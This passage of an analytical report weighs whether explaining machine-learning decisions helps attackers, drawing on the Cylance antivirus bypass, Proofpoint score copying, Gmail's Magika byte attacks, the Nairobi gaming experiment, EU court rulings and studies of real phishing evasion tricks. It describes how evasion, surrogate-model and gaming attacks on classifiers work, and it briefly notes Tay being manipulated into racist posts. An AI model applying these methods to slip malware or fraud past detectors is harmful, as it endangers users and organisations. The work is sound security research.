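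elShehaby and Matrawy also tested what happens when the defender keeps retraining the model on recent traffic. Their experiments indicate that this can weaken attacks even if the training includes no examples of them. A surrogate therefore goes out of date, and so would an old explanation. Network traffic may change faster than borrowers do, which would make retraining a better defence here than it is for the lender.

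In a second paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, though they call such access "highly unrealistic". They tested about 2,200 model configurations. Networks with fewer layers were harder to fool, and so, in general, were networks that used fewer features, because the attacker had fewer numbers to adjust. A simple design did better than deeper models they had trained on examples of attacks. The attacks edited the model's input values directly, so they probably overstate what someone sending real traffic could do. The test is still consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because an explanation adds little risk if a model already withstands an attacker who knows everything about it.

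The objection is strong for systems that never answer outsiders, but much weaker for a product that attackers can install on their own computers.

### Cylance: a closed product that researchers took apart

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. The company had not published the model, but every customer received a copy inside the product. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, two researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber, set out to understand how the model made decisions.

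Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes what Cylance had already revealed about its software. The software could keep detailed logs, which included a score for each file from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. Patents and public talks described parts of the design. The model was encrypted, but the product also contained the means of decrypting it, because the software had to read the model.

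The researchers worked out the rest by studying the code. The model turned each program into about 7,000 features, many of which an attacker could easily influence. The product also had a short list of trusted program families that could override the model's score, probably added because the model had wrongly blocked them. One entry was a popular video game. Ashkenazy and Zini guessed correctly that the model itself had learned to favour programs like it. When they made a known hacking tool resemble the game in a few superficial ways, the tool still worked and its score rose from −852 to +999.

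The same trick worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. In a larger test, 88.54% of 384 malicious files passed. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports that Cylance's own tests put the success rate at 50%. It adds that the difference hardly matters, because the trick would take little effort at either rate and even unskilled attackers could use it.

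Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the project took about a week, including writing the blog post. Neither he nor Zini was an expert in AI. If Cylance had published an explanation of its model, they might have saved most of that week, but no more. Once they had done the work, other attackers could reuse the result without understanding the model.

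Restricting the researchers' access to the product might have protected it better than keeping its design secret. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that they had also tried to get CrowdStrike's software, but it was harder to obtain, while Cylance's was easy to download. This is one recollection about one target, but the researchers' switch to the product that was easier to get fits the earlier cost calculations.

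The researchers published on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance first, because they didn't regard the trick as a software vulnerability. Three days later, Cylance announced a fix. The fix added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had fully fixed the flaw. The Center expected the patch to stop the published trick and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still use the remaining features to find others. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the trick still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was safe, but Skylight couldn't check.

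The amount of work the repair requires is harder to judge than its speed. Ashkenazy thought a quick fix would be easy to defeat, and that removing the bias properly would mean choosing new features, retraining the model and testing it again. A week of work by outsiders could therefore create a much larger job for the vendor.

The same work might take less than a week today. In *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, written for the security consultancy TrustedSec, Elze (2026) argues that language models are already useful for taking defensive products apart and understanding them systematically. If he is right, keeping a design secret inside a product that anyone can install now delays attackers less than it did in 2019.

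### Proofpoint: scores in email headers

Proofpoint's Email Protection filters incoming mail for companies. It attached its spam-scoring details to each message in a header, a part of an email that most readers never see. This transparency was meant only for customers, who used the header mainly to follow the scoring in their other software.

Outsiders could also see the score, because some customers' mail servers returned messages sent to nonexistent addresses with the header still attached. The sender then had an email and its score, the data needed to train a surrogate model.

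In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published the code they used to collect scored emails and build what they called a copy-cat model. The copy could show them which wording earned better scores, so they had in effect made their own explanation from scores alone. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that they used what they learned to write malicious emails that got past the live system.

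The United States government's vulnerability database lists the flaw as CVE-2019-20634 (NIST, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, 2020). Outsiders could collect enough scores to copy the model and learn how to write emails that it would rate more favourably. Entries in the database more often describe mistakes in program code.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this mattered. The copied score came from a spam engine that had no part in detecting viruses or malware, and it was an interim figure that the product didn't use directly to block spam. Most customers also used a newer engine that updated its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

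AVID's account and Proofpoint's can both be true. An interim score may influence the final result, and a customer who relied on the older engine alone would have been more exposed than one who used both. The case shows that the attack was possible, but we can't tell how well it worked, because neither NIST's entry nor Proofpoint's reply gives the number of emails the researchers needed or the share that got through.

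To fix this, Proofpoint advised customers to change their settings to reject mail sent to nonexistent addresses, which would stop the header from going back to outsiders. It also said they could remove the header altogether without making the product less effective. An organisation loses very little by withholding scores from outsiders if its own staff can still see them.

### Magika: a published model inside Gmail

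Google had published the code and parameters of Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail used the same model to help choose a specialised malware scanner for each attachment. If Magika misclassified a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF could go to a scanner that wasn't designed for PDFs. The developers had said that they hadn't designed Magika to resist attacks, and they had invited researchers to attack it.

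In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, sent test files through Gmail with its permission. They confirmed that Gmail's version of the model behaved like the public one, so an attacker could know the exact parameters of a model used by one of the world's largest email services.

Researchers calculated which bytes of a file most influenced Magika's answer and changed as few of them as possible. For seven common file types, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time while keeping the file valid. With more changes, they always succeeded. Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of any file, so 13 bytes is a larger share of its input than of the file itself.

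The 90% refers to fooling Magika, not to getting malware through Gmail. Gmail also checks file names, blocks those ending in ".exe", and appears to send anything ending in ".pdf" to its PDF scanner regardless of Magika's result. For the live test, the researchers took one malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed, removed the ending from its name, and successfully sent it between their own accounts. The file still opened normally on one version of Ubuntu Linux, but on other systems the victim might have had to restore the ending first.

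Nasr and colleagues then tested how well an attacker would do without the exact parameters. They trained surrogates on files from similar sources and tried the resulting attacks on models that had not been used in training the surrogates.

| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success in fooling the model |
|---|---|---|
| The exact parameters | 10 | 90% |
| One surrogate of the same design, trained separately | 10 | 35% |
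| Many surrogates, after the final repair | 50 | 20% |

The first two rows leave out the requirement that the file stay valid, so that they compare only the effect of the attacker's knowledge. Knowing the parameters raised the success rate by 55 percentage points over using a single surrogate. But an attacker who trained more surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them could succeed almost as often as one who had the exact parameters. Withholding the parameters therefore made the attack more work but did not prevent it.

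The researchers also tried making the private model read different parts of the file from the public one. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates could still raise the success rate above 90%. An attacker who could also send test files and see the answers could narrow down which parts the model was reading, and so needed less surrogate training.

Training the model on examples of attacks lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the examples had up to 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% when they had up to 15. An email service handles so many files that even a small drop would affect many people.

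The repair that worked best used a secret key. Before a file reaches the model, the system scrambles its bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. More rounds would make the patterns unreadable to the model as well as to the attacker. Someone who knows the method but not the key can train surrogate models with other keys. The researchers trained 512 of these, but attacks developed on them worked poorly against the original model. The scrambling adds less than a millionth of a second per file.

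This comes close to giving a model the kind of key that the invented lender lacked. Anyone can read how the defence works, and only the key and the trained parameters need to stay secret. The key isn't as good as a cipher's, because the model learns from scrambled bytes, so replacing a leaked key would presumably mean retraining the model. An attacker could still fool the model with full access to the private version or by making a very large number of queries, and even random changes sometimes work if there are enough of them.

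Google has put the new version into Gmail, so the public model no longer matches the one in use.

### What secrecy and publication changed

These three cases show the effects of other disclosures, since none of the companies explained individual decisions to the public, but they still help to estimate what an explanation would have added. For Cylance, it would have saved attackers part of a week, because customers already had the model on their own computers. For the original Magika, it would have added nothing, because attackers could calculate any explanation from the parameters. For Proofpoint, it could have helped attackers more. If the header had listed how much each word contributed, Pearce and Landers would probably have needed far fewer emails to learn what the filter favoured.

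The cases also give limited support to Gorelik's view that openness helps defenders. Nasr and colleagues argue that publishing Magika made attacks easier but also let researchers study a real system and improve it. However, they were Google researchers, and Google could have given them the model without publishing it. Ashkenazy and Zini, who were outsiders, found the flaw in Cylance's product without the company's help. Publication made outside testing easier, but it wasn't necessary for finding either flaw.

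How the companies disclosed their models affected who could find the flaws. Reading Cylance's model took skill in reverse engineering, which the two researchers had. Anyone who knew machine learning could start studying Magika the day it was released. A vendor that publishes a model should therefore expect attackers to study it as closely as friendly researchers do, and test it on that assumption before relying on it for security.

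Whether explanations help attackers matters more for Gmail now that Google publishes one model and uses another. While Gmail used the published model, attackers could already see its parameters, so an explanation of Magika's answers would have told them nothing new. If Gmail now listed the bytes that most affected each decision, attackers could recover some of what the key is meant to hide.

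## People who adapt to a known rule: a field experiment and court cases

Someone who gets a malicious PDF past Gmail's file classifier is trying to get into another person's computer. The loan applicant who moves debt payments into her husband's name doesn't need to break into a network or steal a password, so statistics on how criminals break into networks don't show whether an explanation helped her. That depends on whether she would have moved the debt without it.

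### When changing a feature pays

Computer scientists call this behaviour strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury designs a classifier and wants to classify people by their original features. Contestant knows something about the classifier and can change his features before he is classified. Each change takes money or effort, so he makes one only when the benefit to him is greater.

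Suppose a loan is worth $100 to the refused applicant after subtracting what she must repay. Her z is −0.4, and she needs zero. Moving $100 of monthly debt payments would raise it to zero, and if each dollar moved costs her 20 cents in fees and trouble, she gains $80 overall. Four more years in her job would also raise it to zero, but if a convincing false employment record costs $150 for each year added, she would have to spend $600, more than the loan is worth to her.

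If the benefit is b and each unit of change costs c, nobody will change a feature by more than b/c units. For this applicant, the limit is a change of $500 in debt payments or eight months of employment.

A lender that knows these costs could demand a z of 2 instead of zero, because moving $500 of debt payments raises z by 2. The refused applicant would then have to spend $120 and would give up. But the higher threshold also hurts people who deserve a loan. Someone with a true z of 0.5 has to spend $75 to move $375 of debt payments, and someone with a z of 1 and no debts is refused because she has nothing to move.

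An explanation matters in this model because people can't profit from a change unless they know to make it. If the applicant thinks there is a 10% chance that moving $100 of debt would get her the loan, the attempt is worth $10 to her on average and costs $20, so she doesn't try. A letter saying "With debt payments of $500 you would have been approved" makes success almost certain. An applicant who once worked in lending and had already guessed this learns nothing from the same letter. A letter about years in the job does little harm whoever reads it, because faking them costs too much.

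### When secrecy causes mistakes

Lenders seldom publish their scoring rules, so applicants have to work out what they can. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who try to learn a hidden rule and then game what they have learned. It defines the "price of opacity" as the decision-maker's error rate when the rule is hidden minus its error rate when the rule is public. Both rates are for a rule designed to withstand gaming. If this difference is positive, the decision-maker would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

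Secrecy can backfire on the lender that requires a z of 2. It chose that threshold expecting that a creditworthy applicant with a z of 0.5 would meet it by moving $375 of debt payments. If the lender hides the rule, she may move only $200 or nothing, and the lender would then reject an applicant it wanted to approve.

Ghalme and colleagues give a sufficient condition for hiding a rule to increase errors. Suppose a lender's public rule gets 50 of 1,000 applicants wrong, and hiding it changes 150 decisions. Each change either corrects a mistake or creates one. At most 50 can be corrections, so at least 100 are new mistakes, and the lender ends up with at least 100 wrong decisions instead of 50. Errors must rise whenever hiding the rule changes more than twice as many decisions as the public rule gets wrong.

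This result shows secrecy backfiring only for a lender that already allows for gaming in its rule. A lender that left the bar at zero would not need creditworthy applicants to adjust, and would mostly benefit from confusion among the others. Still, openness can help the decision-maker here, which was impossible in Fenaux and colleagues' game.

### A field experiment in Nairobi

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested these ideas on people with money at stake, which they believe nobody had done before. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they built a smartphone app and recruited 1,557 Kenyan adults to use it. The app imitated digital credit apps, which use data on a person's phone use to decide whether to lend to them. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the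 researchers from lending, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income.

Participants received a new challenge each week. In control weeks, their pay did not depend on how they used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to measure how hard each behaviour was to fake. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during the working day.

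The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by x costs ½cx², so the first few extra texts are easy and later ones get harder. Someone who earns β per action then does best by changing the behaviour by β/c. For texts sent, c was about 0.035, so paying one cent per text would bring about 29 extra texts. For calls made, c was 0.48, so paying one cent per call would bring only about two extra calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

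In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people it classified as, for example, high earners. Participants in the opaque arm learned only the target and the reward, while those in the transparent arm also saw the formula and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives an example of a formula: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts sent or received, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Everyone received at least 50 shillings, and the average payment was between $3.50 and $4. No one who had seen the formula for a target later got an opaque challenge for the same target.

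The researchers also randomly assigned one of two kinds of rule. They fitted the ordinary kind with LASSO, a standard method that selects a few useful features and assumes that people will go on behaving as before. For the robust kind, they used the measured costs to anticipate how people would respond. For income, the two rules paid these amounts, in cents per action:

| Phone use | Ordinary rule | Robust rule | Cost of faking (c) |
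|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 | 0.480 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 | 0.057 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which are hard to fake, and cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters.

People who did not see the formula guessed badly. When the app offered to reward high earners, they made about five fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent 17 or 18 fewer texts. These estimates are too noisy to distinguish individually from zero, but across all targets, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction with the formula, compared with 38.5% without it.

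To measure the damage, the researchers compared what the app paid each person with what it should have paid, given the person's true characteristics. The typical error across all targets was:

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure therefore made the ordinary rule 23% less accurate, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Björkegren and colleagues report that the disclosed robust rule was 9.3% less accurate than the hidden ordinary rule, with a standard error of 4.2 points. This comparison suits a company that now relies on secrecy and wants to know how much accuracy it would lose if it had to publish its rule. Compared with its own hidden version, the disclosed robust rule was about 11% less accurate. The first report of the experiment, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof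 Machine Learning* (2020), gave similar estimates of 23% for the ordinary rule and about 8% for the robust one.

For income alone, the ordinary rule's error rose by only 13 cents and the robust rule's error fell by 4 cents. Neither change is distinguishable from noise. Each of these figures comes from at most 90 weekly results, compared with more than 1,200 for each pooled figure.

The experiment gave participants much more help than a refusal letter would. They saw the complete formula and had a calculator to test it, and when they joined, the researchers had explained ways to change different behaviours. The payments were also close in size to a typical digital loan, but nobody had to repay them. This suggests that an ordinary explanation would do less damage than the experiment's 23%. But the damage could also be greater outside the experiment, because participants had only a week to respond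 to each challenge, and in a real market someone who found a good trick could have sold it.

The researchers' model had also predicted that disclosure would raise the ordinary rule's error to $7.78, much higher than the actual $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule, $4.02, was close to the observed $4.13.

### Gaming a rule that nobody has explained

Hiding a decision rule protects against fraud only if people cannot work the rule out. Björkegren and colleagues retell a Bloomberg story about a man who studied a digital lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he had worked out the rule, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. An explanation of the rule might have saved him most of those months. It would have been no use to the lender's other customers who had no thought of fraud, though it is hard to say how many of them would have started committing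 it.

People can sometimes guess what a decision depends on from the questions they are asked, without an explanation or an experiment. In one study that Björkegren and colleagues cite, a census in Indonesia added a question about owning a flat-screen television. On a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem poorer. Applicants could learn about as much from the lender's application form, which asks about all four features.

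Companies usually combine secrecy with retraining, so that a trick stops working after a while. Björkegren and colleagues ran a simulation in which this approach fails. Their rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people began to game it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, but people adapted to the new rule too, and in the next round the error rose above 4,200 again. After a thousand rounds, retraining was still alternating between bad and worse rules. A rule designed to account for gaming had an error of about 7. The researchers chose numbers that made manipulation very harmful, so the simulation shows that retraining can fail but provides little evidence of how often it does.

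Legal scholars disagree about how much it matters that people adapt to a known rule. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe how an algorithm estimates something hard to observe, such as reliability, from signs that are easier to observe. People change those signs, designers adjust the algorithm in response, and each round affects accuracy and fairness. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that people can game a decision only in a narrow range of situations, even if they know everything about how it works. They also warn that decision-makers tend to prefer more secrecy than is good for society.

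The lender's four features support much of the second argument. An applicant can't undo a payment she missed last year. Earning more makes her a better borrower, so the lender should want her to try. Faking years of employment costs more than the loan is worth. But she can move debt cheaply without becoming any more likely to repay. A lender worried about gaming could disclose the other three features and look for a better way to measure debt, perhaps by counting the whole household's debts.

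But the Nairobi results show that the narrow range can include a feature that a model relies on heavily. The ordinary rule gave considerable weight to text messages because they predicted income when nobody had a reason to fake them. A 23% loss of accuracy matters, but the designers could cut it by more than half without hiding anything.

### The Dutch state's defence of SyRI

The Dutch government cited the fear that people would game the system when it defended SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which was designed to detect benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), bodies such as municipalities and the tax administration could ask a minister to link their records on people's work, taxes, property and housing. SyRI then produced risk reports naming people or companies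 that seemed worth investigating. The authorities could use a report for two years without having to tell the person it concerned, who could find out only by asking to consult a register.

The state kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour. It also did not give the judges information they could use to check its account of the system.

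How good the state's reason for secrecy was depends on the indicator. An earlier Dutch project called Waterproof compared water consumption with the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. If low consumption makes an address look empty, anyone who knows this can leave a tap running, so secrecy protects that indicator. It doesn't do the same for past fines, because people can't change them after learning that they count. The state treated every indicator as if people could manipulate it.

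On 5 February 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The judges found no fair balance between the aim of fighting fraud and the intrusion into people's lives, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". They declared that the legislation had no binding effect. According to a University of Antwerp summary, the law also gave benefit recipients too little insight into the indicators and how the model worked.

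The judges objected that the state had interfered with the privacy of many people through a system that neither those people nor a court could check. A government that wants to keep some indicators secret therefore has to find another way to let somebody check them. The ruling did not settle whether publishing the list of indicators would have helped fraudsters game the system.

### An explanation without the formula

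Five years later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a private company's claim to secrecy. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the company had assessed her, Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not told her enough, and CK then had to go to court again to have that decision enforced.

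The company had told CK that her credit standing was very good. But according to the Viennese court that heard the second case, the company's actual profile of her treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The information she received was apparently false, and she could not have discovered this from the information itself.

An expert appointed by that court thought the company should give CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. The company should also supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. These disclosures would be close to ideal for someone who wants to copy a model. Tramèr and colleagues had to send Amazon's service many queries to find out where such intervals began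 and ended.

On 27 February 2025, however, the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. It added that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because most people could not understand them. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court suggests telling a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

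This suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation. The judgment therefore does not require companies to give their parameters to every customer who asks, but it favours a kind of explanation that helps people copy a model, as the copying experiments showed. Such an explanation also tells an applicant who is willing to game the rule what to change. The risk depends on what the company puts in the letter, because she could fake information about her debts but not about her missed payments.

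The judges also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law had generally done.

The case concerned commercial secrecy, which does not automatically cover a worry about gaming. Under EU law, a trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. A lender might be able to show this for its whole scoring formula, but it would have a harder time showing it for the fact that missed payments count against an applicant, because most applicants know that.

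Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that organisations base on output from certain high-risk AI systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. That person can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data protection right, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 can also help people when a member of staff makes the final decision. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but excludes the detection of financial fraud, where the argument for secrecy is usually stronger.

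The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, have postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and it is unclear whether a refused applicant can rely on it before then.

### Showing the whole rule to a few people

Both cases support a compromise in which the applicant gets a short explanation and a court, regulator or auditor can examine the whole system. The invented lender could tell the refused applicant that her income and missed payments counted against her, and give an auditor all five numbers. The auditor could put her details into the formula, get a z of −0.4, and confirm that the lender had applied its own rule and described it truthfully. CK needed someone to do this kind of check. The applicant would learn little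 that could help her game the formula, and the auditor would not gain a loan by gaming it.

EU law already partly protects material that a company hands over in this way. Staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, judges can restrict documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. They can also publish a version of the ruling with the secrets removed.

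Limiting disclosure to officials does not always prevent manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where the government told local officials the rule for deciding who was eligible for social programmes. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Unlike an independent auditor, the officials had residents and voters to please. Every extra copy of a model can also be stolen, and an intruder with an auditor's password would get the whole model. This is one of the few places where ordinary network security directly affects the risk from gaming.

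An auditor could also test a company's claim that openness would lead to gaming. Björkegren and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that a regulator can estimate how much disclosure would worsen a rule's performance without disclosing the rule. The regulator pays a sample of people to change one behaviour at a time, measures how much they change it, and calculates how the rule would perform if everyone knew it. In Nairobi, this calculation predicted that the ordinary rule would perform far worse than it did, so a regulator should treat the estimate as a rough guide.

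A survey would cost less than an experiment. The researchers asked people hypothetical questions about how they would respond to payments and built robust rules from the answers. For income, their model predicted an error of $3.88 for the ordinary rule after disclosure, $3.64 for the rule based on the survey and $3.59 for the one based on the experiment. For intelligence, the survey did not improve the rule. A lender could ask its applicants which of the four features they could most easily change, to learn whether any besides debt were a concern.

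## What attackers have been seen doing to models in use

Most of the attackers in the earlier tests were researchers, and researchers also recruited the people who gamed the app in Nairobi. Criminals and competitors rarely publish their methods, so we learn about them from incident records, the logs of companies they attacked, and surveys of people who run models.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

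At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security in Dagstuhl, Germany, several people from industry seemed untroubled by the large academic literature on fooling models and said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) set out to check this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They started with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, and found no incident that they could trace to a deliberately misleading input of the kind researchers study, or to anyone calculating gradients.

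They then asked a security company for data from a detector that was already protecting its customers against phishing websites, which imitate a well-known company's pages to collect passwords. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that this kind of detector compares the look of a page with the real pages of brands such as PayPal and calculates a confidence score for the page being an imitation. The detector blocks the page if the score is high, treats it as harmless if the score is low, and puts it in a queue for human analysts if the score is in between.

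In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages left the company's detector uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues went through them by hand and found that the vast majority were simply unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked more closely at a small part of the rest and released screenshots of 100 evasive pages. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry on the case. A copy of that entry, PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, lists how often each trick appeared:

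| Trick | Count |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Using multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Adding background patterns | 8 |
| Obscuring the login | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages presumably combined several tricks. Most of these tricks need only an image editor, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that such techniques have been known for decades.

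These attackers would probably have learned little from an explanation. Someone who blurs a logo has already guessed that the detector looks at logos, so he would learn nothing new from "Blocked because the logo resembles PayPal's", though it might stop a beginner from wasting time on background patterns. An exact confidence score for each version of a page would help more, because the attacker could see which trick worked best.

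The sampling method limits what the study can show. If the company's detector worked like the one that Draganovic and colleagues describe, its analysts saw only the pages that it scored in the middle range. An attacker who used gradients well would push the detector's confidence so low that it passed the page without human review. The study therefore shows that crude tricks can make a commercial detector uncertain, but the most successful attacks would have been missing from the data. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write "we cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for better methods of recognising such attacks afterwards.

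According to the ATLAS entry, other parts of the company's system still identified the pages that got past the model as phishing. A page that reaches someone's screen must also fool that person, and a badly blurred logo may give it away. Draganovic and colleagues showed evasive pages to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages fooled almost everyone, including computer specialists, but most participants easily spotted others.

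### What fooling a model costs

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past detectors they couldn't see inside. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, each team received ten phishing websites and had to change their source code, without changing how the pages looked, until each of seven models put the probability of phishing below 0.1. Every success earned a point, and ties went to the team that had used fewer queries.

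The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Submitting a complete set of solutions took 70 queries, so a perfect explanation of all seven models could have saved the winners at most 250. Time probably mattered more than queries. In the organisers' own tests, a full score took a few days of intense effort. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solutions and the winning team was the last, so a criminal who pays nothing for queries would prefer the third-placed team's approach.

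Researchers rarely measure these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacking or defending machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Their conference poster quotes the view that, for a criminal business, calculating how to alter an input is cheap compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious signature. If that is right, explanations mainly reduce the smaller cost.

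Facebook's spam detector has four layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The result arrives after a delay and reflects several layers, so spammers can't easily tell what stopped them. If Facebook explained only the last layer's decisions, a spammer would learn nothing from this about the layers that catch most attacks.

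### When a rare attack is still worth stopping

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, looked for real attacks in the research literature and found limited evidence. They note that an earlier survey of attacks on recommender systems documented no cases outside the laboratory, and that a survey of poisoning identified no real-life examples. In one famous case, ordinary Twitter users looking for flaws needed no specialist technique to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist messages.

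Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't pay to harden their models, because attacks are unlikely or because cheaper measures outside the model work better. They support this with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that hardening would cost. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, while a hardened model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. If every mistake costs the same, hardening breaks even when

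z = A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a hardened version is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, a drop of no more than 0.95 percentage points. This leaves out the extra computation needed for training, which can be 100 to 1,000 times as much for the hardened version.

The assumption about equal costs matters a great deal. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An ordinary borrower may give the money back or a court may recover it, but a fraudster may have sent it to a country that won't cooperate. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, their equation gives

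z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

For k = 10, the lender could give up about 8.7 points of accuracy and still break even.

A lender could estimate the cost of an explanation the same way, by multiplying the number of extra successful attacks by the loss from each. If explanations in refusal letters raised successful frauds from 10 to 12 in every 10,000 applications, and each fraud cost $5,000, they would add $1 to the cost of each application. The lender could then decide whether fewer complaints and better-informed customers were worth that amount. Estimating the number of extra frauds is the hard part, and a database with no recorded attacks doesn't help with it.

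### How many models outsiders can reach

Many attack papers assume that an outsider can send a model thousands of inputs, or even read its parameters. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked 271 people who work with AI whether this was true of their own projects. The anonymous survey ran from April to July 2023 and recruited participants through social media, professional groups and personal contacts. About half of them had models in production.

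The largest group of respondents, 32.8%, let outsiders send inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to inputs, outputs, training data or parameters, and 7.4% let them send inputs but not see the outputs. A further quarter left at least one of these questions unanswered. Only 4.1%, or about 11 people, met the conditions for evasion with full knowledge of the model. Removing the requirement that the attacker have the parameters raised the share to 34.6%.

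Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that participants allowed with the number that 40 papers on copying models had needed:

| Queries available to an outsider | Share of participants | Copying papers that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | n/a |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
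| Unlimited | 15.5% | n/a |

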